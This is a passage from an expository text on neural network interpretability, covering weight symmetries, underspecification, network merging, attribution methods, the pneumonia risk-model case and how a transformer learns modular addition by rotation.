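If two networks of the same size have no such redundancy and give the same output for every input, they can differ only in the order and signs of their hidden units. Sussmann also proved that a smaller network can compute the same function only if at least one of these four conditions holds.

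Redundant hidden units let many more weight settings compute the same function. For example, 3·tanh(a) can be written as tanh(a) + 2·tanh(a), as 10·tanh(a) − 7·tanh(a), or in infinitely many other ways. Redundant networks make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible weight settings, but Farrugia-Roberts warns that training doesn't pick settings at random and may favour them. He also gives a procedure that removes the redundant hidden units, makes the remaining incoming weights positive and sorts the units. This procedure gives any two equivalent networks of this type the same weights.

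A later paper, *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, extends the theorem to tanh networks with many layers, provided that no bias is zero and certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. Weights with many decimals almost always meet these conditions, but the round numbers in a hand-made example often don't. In *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) ask whether the function a network computes also determines its architecture. They read the earlier results as suggesting that it does, up to symmetries and under similar conditions.

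Farrugia-Roberts cites similar theorems for ReLU networks, but these also have exceptions. For example, ReLU(a + c) − ReLU(−a − c) − c equals a for every value of c, yet reordering or rescaling the units cannot change one value of c into another.

Two networks that compute exactly the same function usually have the same weights, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the hidden units. But the theorems that show this assume that the networks agree on every input, and a data set contains only finitely many. The sum and difference networks, for example, agree on all four training records but compute different functions.

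### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for the same ambiguity in full-sized systems. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Held-out data can expose a network that has only memorised its examples. But if the training patients all took whole tablets, the held-out patients did too, so the held-out data can't test what the network predicts for someone who takes half a tablet.

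Underspecification also occurs in models whose parameters are easy to interpret. The standard model of an epidemic has a transmission rate β and a number of days D for which people stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. Setting β = 0.3 and D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does setting β = 0.7 and D = 2. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and less than 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

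In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

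The spread between copies is the important part of the result, and it must come from the random seed, because nothing else changed. A flaw in the training data, such as surgical ink marks next to skin lesions that doctors already thought were cancerous, should mislead every copy in much the same way.

The effect varied with the test. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings, the standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.2 points. Even though their accuracy was similar, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for about 51% of the ObjectNet images on average, and for about 16% of the ordinary ones. A larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, was more accurate but still underspecified. Across 30 versions of it, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

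The medical evidence is more limited. Ten models for detecting eye disease in retinal images, again differing only in a random starting point, varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from training. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type. Among ten models for skin conditions, accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain for only one of the four skin types tested. D'Amour and colleagues call the skin analysis exploratory. They also found that language models differing only in their random seeds relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees.

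### Matching networks by reordering their units

Some of the apparent difference between trained networks comes only from the order of their hidden units. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks trained by gradient descent on the same task are closely related once their hidden units are put in matching order. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this by merging networks.

The order of hidden units matters when two networks are merged by averaging their weights. Swapping the two hidden units of the difference network doesn't change its function. But if a researcher averages the weights of the original and the swapped copy, each hidden unit receives a − b in one network and b − a in the other, so its averaged incoming weights are zero and the merged network outputs 0 for every patient. If the researcher first puts the units back in matching order, the average is the original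 network.

The fastest method in *Git Re-Basin* reorders the hidden units of one trained network, layer by layer, so that their weights match another network's as closely as possible. It repeats this until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes and needs no training data. Ainsworth and colleagues then measure the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss barrier is the amount by which the highest loss on this line exceeds the average loss of the two networks. A barrier of zero means that every network on the line works about as well as the original two.

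They reached a zero barrier for networks that classify handwritten digits, and for ResNets trained on small photographs if the networks were wide enough. At the standard width, a barrier remained. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, reordering cut the barrier by 67%, and an evenly merged ResNet-50 classified 51% of the images correctly, compared with 1.4% for a rival matching method. Their method also failed early in training and on several architectures. These failures don't disprove the conjecture, because there are far too many orderings to check and a better one might exist.

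Some pairs of networks don't match in any order. Merging the sum network with the difference network in the order given above produces ReLU(a) − 0.5·ReLU(b − 0.5), which predicts −0.25 for a patient on B alone, although the correct answer is 1. Merging them in the other order produces the same error for a patient on A alone. Ainsworth and colleagues built a similar pair with two hidden layers. Both networks check whether one input is negative and another positive, but they make the two checks in opposite layers, and no reordering makes them merge well. The researchers conclude that the training procedure is responsible when trained networks do match, because the architecture also permits networks that don't.

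Two networks with zero barrier between them can still compute different functions. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged five digit classifiers, the test loss fell from between 0.111 and 0.153 for the separate networks to 0.073, while accuracy fell from about 98.6% to 98.3%. If the five had been reordered copies of one network, merging them would have changed neither number. The barrier is also normally measured on familiar kinds of data, so a low barrier is no evidence that two networks would give the same answers on pixelated photographs.

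To merge several networks, the original method reorders each one to resemble the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may itself be a poor network, as in the case where every output was 0. Its alternative, which takes more computation, merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs until one network remains, so eight networks need three rounds.

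### Many explanations of one network

More than one explanation may fit even a single set of weights. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which concerns mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover an understandable algorithm from a network's internal parts. They trained networks small enough that they could list all the possible explanations instead of stopping at the first that worked.

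"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" (Méloux et al., 2025) uses as its main example a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. One search found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR after everything else is removed. The paper then labels each hidden unit in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits the unit's values. On average, 535.8 complete labelings fit each circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

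Taken alone, one hidden unit in the sum network can be labelled as either an OR gate or an AND gate. Its value, ReLU(a + b), is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four patients. It is an OR gate if every value above 0.5 counts as "true", and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. The rest of the network rules out AND, because the other hidden unit is already an AND gate. If both were AND gates, both would be false for a patient on no drugs and for a patient on A alone, although the network's outputs for these patients differ. In a network with more hidden units, more combinations of labels can be consistent with the outputs.

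In the other search, Méloux and colleagues started from two logical algorithms for XOR and looked in the network for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches with no unnecessary restrictions on the neurons' values, including matches for both algorithms.

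As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one labeled circuit. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

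These counts overstate the conflict between explanations, because many may differ only by a unit or connection that hardly matters. The circuit test is also lenient, because a part that computes XOR on its own may not be the part the whole network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would also require a reason for leaving out the rest of the network. Networks that had to compute up to four logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

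Explanations of a network may not need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept several explanations of it for the same reason.

### Which ambiguities matter

Reordering, sign flips and rescaling cannot change any of a network's predictions. They cause problems only for methods whose results depend on them, such as averaging unmatched networks or ranking inputs by squared weights. A researcher can test a score for this fault by rescaling a hidden unit and checking whether the score changes.

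The choice between competing explanations matters if they predict different results when someone changes the network, but not if they differ only in their labels. For example, one person might say that ReLU(a + b − 1) in the sum network cancels the predicted relief for patients on both drugs, while another might say that the unit has no effect. Deleting the unit rules out the second explanation, because the prediction for those patients changes from 0 to 2.

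Disagreement outside the training data matters most, because the hospital may one day prescribe half tablets. Neither network was trained on patients taking that dose, so better methods of reading weights cannot establish which network is right about them. But the weights do show where the two networks disagree, while their identical scores on the training records do not. When each network has two hidden units, a reader can find the half-tablet case by hand, and a single patient on that dose would show which network is right. For two ResNet-50 networks with different weights, nobody can work out from the weights which photographs to test.

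## A pneumonia risk network whose rules could not be checked

In the mid-1990s, a large US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recall that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a relative of linear regression that predicts probabilities. A different kind of model had alerted them to the danger, and nobody had found anything wrong in the networks' weights.

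That model was a rule learner, which produces if-then rules that people can read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But if a program had used this rule to decide whom to treat at home, they would have missed the care that lowered their risk.

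The main database covered 78 hospitals and 14,199 inpatients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died. Because it included only inpatients, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) had to assume in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma.

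The researchers could have repaired the asthma problem in the network, for example by removing the asthma variable and retraining. In the logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, correcting it meant changing one coefficient. They were more worried about similar rules in the network they didn't know of. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home.

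The network in the 1997 study had only eight hidden units and about 600 weights, yet Cooper and colleagues call it a black box and say it is difficult to inspect what such a network has learned. If Søgaard is right that small models are never inference-opaque, a network with 600 weights must already count as large.

### How much accuracy was at stake

Caruana and colleagues report that on one data set the network ranked patients by risk with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression (guessing gives 0.5). These figures match results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a smaller group of 2,287 patients. The paper predicted "dire outcomes", which included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. Of the 79 test patients with a dire outcome, 34 died.

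The gap partly reflects a poor result for logistic regression, which scored 0.774 after training on 1,601 patients but 0.829 after training on only 800. The 2005 paper suggests that the regression's variable selection may explain the lower score. The rule learner scored 0.851 with 35 rules, not significantly worse than the network's 0.863.

On the larger database, Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead over logistic regression at about 0.02. The 1997 study instead counted deaths among the patients each model rated lowest-risk. The error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other, and none differed significantly from logistic regression. So the project gave up less accuracy than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests.

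Small gains could still matter. In the 2005 test, doctors following the network would have sent 394 of 686 patients home, and five of those 394 had a dire outcome. Doctors actually sent 280 home, five of whom had a dire outcome. But 132 of the 394 had received hospital treatment, so nobody knows how they would have fared without it.

### A model with a plot for each variable

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger database with a generalized additive model, which gives every variable its own function:

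log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ can be a curve of any shape, which the training program fits with small decision trees. A reader can plot it and see the variable's contribution at every value. Each fᵢⱼ describes an interaction between two variables and can be drawn as a heat map. The hospital's two drugs would need one such map, which would show their effects cancelling out. The pneumonia model had 46 single-variable terms and interaction terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

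The terms add up to a risk score that converts to a probability. A score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, roughly the average. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that score to at least −1.2 and the risk to at least 23%.

Additive models also have an identifiability problem, because adding 5 to the age curve and subtracting 5 from the asthma term would change no prediction. Caruana and colleagues solve this by shifting every term so that its average over the training patients is zero. An expert can then delete a term without changing the average score.

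The asthma term was negative, consistent with the rule learner's output, and a doctor could set it to zero or redraw it as positive. Removing asthma from the data and retraining would be less safe, because the model might learn part of the same pattern from a related variable such as wheezing. The plots also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers on the 1990s project had not recognised either pattern.

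The heart-rate plot showed that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, which meant normal or not measured, and that no recorded values fell between 40 and 120.

This model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests. Caruana and colleagues' table of results doesn't include a neural network, but AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, describes the model as equal in accuracy to the best of the 1990s networks. The plots show how the model predicts risk, but they don't explain the disease itself. For example, predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects retirement, different treatment of the very old, or chance.

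### Contributions from the network's behaviour

A network's weights offer no such plots, and scores like those the ecologists computed from weights can mislead. Attribution methods instead measure how the output responds to the inputs. The simplest is the input gradient, the derivative of the output f with respect to each variable at the patient's values x:

gradient of j = ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ

A derivative describes only the effect of very small changes. Asthma is either present or absent, so a slight increase in it has no medical meaning. The 1997 network also received temperature twice, as a number and as a category, and the derivative with respect to the number holds the category fixed.

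Integrated gradients covers larger changes. It compares the patient with a baseline b, such as a patient whose inputs are all zero, and averages the derivative along the straight line between them:

IG of j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xⱼ dα

For a patient on one tablet of each drug and a baseline of no drugs, the drug network's derivative with respect to A is +1 on the first half of the line from baseline to patient and −1 on the second half. These cancel, so A's share is 0, and so is B's.

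The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Let v(S) be the network's output when the variables in the set S have the patient's values and the others have baseline values. With p variables, the share of j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. This is the average change in output when j switches to the patient's value, over all the orders in which the variables could switch. With 46 variables there are about 70 trillion sets in all, so the popular software SHAP relies on approximations or shortcuts.

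With two drugs there are only two orders. Drug A switches either first or second, so

φ_A = ½[v(A) − v(neither)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)]

For the patient on both drugs and a baseline of no drugs, this is ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = 0. If the baseline is a patient on A alone, A never changes, so its share is 0. Adding B lowers the output from 1 to 0 in either order, so B's share is −1. In SHAP, the baseline is often an average over several patients.

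| Baseline | Share of A | Share of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drugs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B alone | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of the four kinds of patient | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Integrated gradients gives the same numbers here. Every row is correct, but each compares the patient with a different person. A doctor who saw only the first row might conclude that the drugs don't matter, even though stopping either one would lower this patient's pain by one point.

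People do draw such conclusions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival.

With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients would also average in derivatives that the pneumonia data did not constrain. The network had no training examples with heart rates between 40 and 120, and the line from a heart rate of zero to one of 150 crosses that range.

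### Saliency maps and random weights

An attribution method can colour each pixel of an image by its share of the classifier's output, producing a saliency map. A program that only detects edges would draw much the same picture as a convincing-looking map that traces the outline of a bird.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests of whether a saliency map explains what a network learned. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either layer by layer until the whole network is random or in a single layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. The weights encode what the network learned, so a map that barely changes can't be explaining it. The second compares the network's maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

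According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of the field, these tests showed that the results of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do not depend on the network's weights or training data. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative signals as it works back through the ReLUs. For example, the network ReLU(2a + b) − ReLU(2a) equals b when both inputs are positive, so its derivatives are 0 for a and 1 for b. Guided backpropagation drops the path with the negative output weight and assigns 2 to a and 1 to b. Garson's algorithm made the same kind of error by dropping signs.

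Other researchers have questioned how much the test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to name one or the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Its failure in the original test may therefore be partly due to the images, because a faithful map and an edge detector may highlight the same pixels when a picture contains only one object.

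Methods that leave the gradients unmodified do better. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the maps from all of these methods, including a version of SHAP, changed when the weights were randomized. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell almost to zero once the last layer was randomized.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to HiT, a new image classifier designed to show which patches of an image influence its output. HiT's maps of those patches changed a great deal when the weights were randomised, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong. The check can expose a method that ignores the weights, but a method can depend on the weights and still give a wrong picture of what they do. Garson's scores,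 for example, would also change under randomisation, yet they can rank an irrelevant input first.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if its shares add up to the output for the patient minus the average output for the baseline. It is linear if each variable's share depends only on that variable's function when the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable.

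The problem already appears with one variable. Completeness then fixes its share as f(x) − f(b), which depends only on the two end points. Consider two networks with a positive input a:

f₁ = ReLU(a)

f₂ = 3·ReLU(a) − 4·ReLU(a − 0.5)

Both functions output 0 at a = 0 and 1 at a = 1, so with a baseline of 0, every complete method must give a share of 1 at a = 1 in both. But a small increase in a from 1 raises the first output and lowers the second. The input gradient distinguishes them, since it is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. Linearity extends the problem to networks with many inputs, because a variable can have its own separate function there too.

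The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the patient's value, with some of the baseline lying outside the small range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

Suppose an analyst uses only the attributions to judge whether raising an input raises the output. Let s₁ be the analyst's lowest success rate on any network where it does, and s₂ the lowest on any network where it doesn't. By the theorem, s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1, a limit that tossing a coin already reaches because it is right half the time in both cases.

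This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might avoid the worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and compared the attributions with how the output changed when they varied one input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which inputs mattered and which direction of change would raise the output. On simple tabular data, plain gradients and other local methods could do better. On images, every method was near chance, but the test varied one pixel at a time, and people rarely want to know about a single pixel.

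*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution fails even for very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. In the drug network, a joint score for A and B could show that they cancel each other out, which their separate scores can't show.

### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model many times to find out. The pneumonia researchers could have taken each test patient without asthma, switched the asthma input to "yes", and recorded whether the predicted risk fell. They would also have had to raise the input for the patient's number of diseases by one, because otherwise the inputs would have described an impossible patient.

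Repeating this for all 46 variables would have been feasible even in the 1990s. It would probably have revealed the asthma rule, if the network had learned it, and perhaps the rules for lung disease and chest pain. (Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks had learned the asthma rule, because the rule learner had.) The network was therefore opaque partly because of the methods used to examine it. Interactions are harder to rule out, since 46 variables form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, whereas an additive model with ten pair terms has only ten interactions to check.

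### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, draws a stricter conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, particularly when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. If many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be readable.

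The pneumonia results support her on accuracy. Her argument is harder to apply to a larger model that Caruana and colleagues built to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The model matched the best black box they tried, with an AUC of 0.78, but had more than 4,000 terms. Because there were too many terms to examine one by one, they showed the most influential ones for individual patients.

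In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London responds to demands for explanation in medicine by pointing out that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work, and that verifying a method's accuracy can matter more than explaining it. But the asthma rule would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, because the test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients. Only a trial that changed where patients were treated could have exposed the flaw, and it would have put those patients at some risk.

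People may also use a readable model badly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the model's inner workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Rudin's case is strongest where experts have time to examine a model before anyone uses it, as the pneumonia researchers did. Some researchers hope to avoid the choice by training networks with so few connections that people can read them.

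### What the law requires of an explanation

European law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22. The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as too poor.

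The court held that the customer can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the competing interests.

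By this standard, a company could publish every weight in a network without explaining the network's decision. It could follow the court's suggestion by running the network again with, say, a higher income, without understanding the weights. A list of Shapley values would be a poor substitute, since income can have a Shapley value of zero even if a higher income would have changed the decision.

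## A network that changes its method while learning modular addition

To test the stronger version of the claim that learned rules change during training, researchers need a network whose method they can identify before and after the change. The best-studied example comes from networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock, because 7 + 8 = 15 and a clock starts again after 12. The number at which counting starts again, here 12, is called the modulus.

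### Late success on unseen problems

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to fill in the blanks in tables of such operations. The networks were transformers, the design used in language models, and had about 400,000 weights. Each number was given as a separate symbol, so the input didn't show that 8 comes after 7.

In the most striking run by Power and colleagues, a network learned division modulo 97 by training on half of all the possible problems. It answered nearly all of these correctly in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only at around a million steps. Power and colleagues called this late jump "grokking". A developer who stopped the run at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

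The delay grew quickly as the training data shrank. For one operation, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. For x³ + xy² + y, no network generalised in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. Their task was addition modulo 113, which has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems. They trained the network on 30% of these and tested it on the rest. It had one attention layer, which combines signals from different positions in the input and can multiply them, followed by 512 hidden units with ReLUs.

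They found that the network treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Their sum is 450°, and subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 90°, which is 3.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It then needs the coordinates for the sum of two angles, and trigonometry supplies them:

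cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The cosine and sine are about −0.87 and −0.5 for 7, and −0.5 and −0.87 for 8. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) lies at 90°, so the answer is again 3.

The network chooses an answer by scoring each candidate c with the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. On the 12-hour clock, the right answer, 3, scores 1, and its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998, so a little noise could make the network choose the wrong one.

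The network solves this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Suppose a second 12-hour clock moves 150° per hour instead of 30°. On that clock, the right answer still scores 1, but its neighbours, 2 and 4, score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A circle's frequency is how many times the numbers go around it as they run from 0 to 113.

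### Finding the circles and testing them

The raw weights don't make any of this visible. The cosines for the 150° clock, from 0 to 11, are 1, −0.87, 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0.87, −1, 0.87, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and −0.87. Few readers would recognise a circle in that list, and a real network mixes several such lists together. A Fourier transform rewrites a list as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each frequency. It turns the 150° list into a single wave of frequency 5.

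When Nanda and colleagues applied this transform to the weights that receive the input numbers, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and later parts of the network used five of those. They also found the trigonometric identity. For frequency 14, one of the signals that the final weights read from the hidden units was close to

44.6 · cos x · cos y − 43.6 · sin x · sin y

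The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula with waves of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in the unit's output.

A formula can fit a network's signals without describing what the network relies on, so the researchers also ran ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests the rest was mostly noise. When they replaced the outputs of the 433 hidden units with the formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy didn't change.

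These tests are stricter than the circuit search in the XOR networks because they also showed that the network fails without the part the researchers identified. Four more networks with different random seeds used the same method but with different frequencies, so their weights differed.

### Three phases

Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies to measure how far the method had developed at each point in training. They defined two of these "progress measures". Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in its scores, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the network's loss on its training problems when the key frequencies are removed, so it stays low as long as memorised answers are enough to solve those problems.

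| Phase | Steps | Loss on training problems | Loss on unseen problems | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays low | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The two ordinary loss curves were flat for 8,000 steps while the network was replacing one method with another. To see how this can happen, suppose the right answer to a training problem needs 10 points, which can come from memory, from rotation or from both. The total is 10 whether rotation supplies 2 points and memory 8 or the other way round, so the training loss doesn't change.

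On an unseen problem, rotation still adds its points to the right answer. The memorising part has no stored answer for this problem, so suppose it adds its points to a wrong number. The right answer loses 2 to 8 at first, then 4 to 6, and finally wins 6 to 4. Accuracy jumps only at that last step, although rotation has been gaining throughout. In the real network, too, before the cleanup, the key frequencies alone gave better answers than the whole network did.

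The cleanup removes most of what the network had memorised, so someone with only the finished weights would not learn that it had once used another method. The strong version of the claim about changing rules is therefore true for this network. The case also fits Søgaard's view that training-opacity comes from missing records, because researchers found the change in the history of the run. But they had to understand the finished network before they knew what to look for in that history. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as the usual order for progress measures and calls grokking the setting in which researchers have demonstrated them most completely.

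A switch of this kind is visible only when training data is scarce. When Nanda and colleagues trained the same kind of network on 60% or more of the problems, it generalised immediately. With 10% or 20%, it did not generalise within 40,000 steps.

### Why weight decay favours rotation

Weight decay penalises large weights by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, a weight loses 0.1% of its size per step, so it halves about every 700 steps unless gradient updates counteract the decay.

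Memorising incurs more of this penalty because the network needs weights for some 3,800 separate answers, whereas rotation uses the same few waves however many problems there are. In the invented example, suppose each point requires 3 units of squared weight if it comes from memory and 1 unit if it comes from rotation. Moving one point from memory to rotation leaves the training answers unchanged and reduces the total squared weight by 2 units. Weight decay therefore keeps pushing the network towards rotation after the training loss has stopped falling.

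Other runs fit this account. With modulus 53, the training set has only about 840 problems, so memorising should be easy. Those networks never generalised at the original weight decay, but they did when the researchers made it five times as strong. With modulus 401, there are about 48,000 training problems, and the networks learned the general method from the start. Without weight decay, the original network never switched, and its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the rotation method never formed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the idea that the two methods compete also led Varma and colleagues (2023) to predict, and then observe, "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on less data.

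However, weight decay can't be the only cause of grokking. The million-step run by Power and colleagues didn't use it. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, while the overall size of the weights kept growing. It concludes that neither weight decay nor shrinking weights is fundamental to grokking.

Nanda and colleagues had already found that dropout, which disables random hidden units during training, can also produce the switch. They suggest that in runs without weight decay or dropout, sudden instabilities in training might favour simpler solutions. This is speculation, but it would reconcile the results. It is safer to conclude that weight decay drove the switch in their network and that other factors can cause it in other networks.

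Adjusting the size of the weights is still a useful way to control grokking. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trace grokking to a mismatch in how the training loss and the test loss depend on that size. They used this idea to produce grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tasks like these.

### What made these weights readable

Nanda and colleagues' network has more than 220,000 weights, far fewer than a language model but over 350 times as many as the pneumonia network whose rules nobody could check. The arithmetic network was still the easier of the two to understand, so size alone does not make networks unreadable.

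The main difference is that modular addition has a known mathematical structure. The researchers could recognise the trigonometric rule for adding angles from a pair of nearly equal coefficients. Nobody has a comparable formula for deaths from pneumonia. Changing coordinates from numbers to frequencies also shortened the description, because five waves replaced tables of thousands of weights. The network was small enough for the researchers to examine every hidden unit and run all 12,769 problems. Even so, Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

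### The clock and the pizza

Even with these advantages, researchers disagree about the method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the rotation method the "clock" and describes another, the "pizza", in networks of nearly the same design. The paper uses modulus 59 and compares a standard transformer with one whose attention is fixed, so that layer can only add signals, not multiply them.

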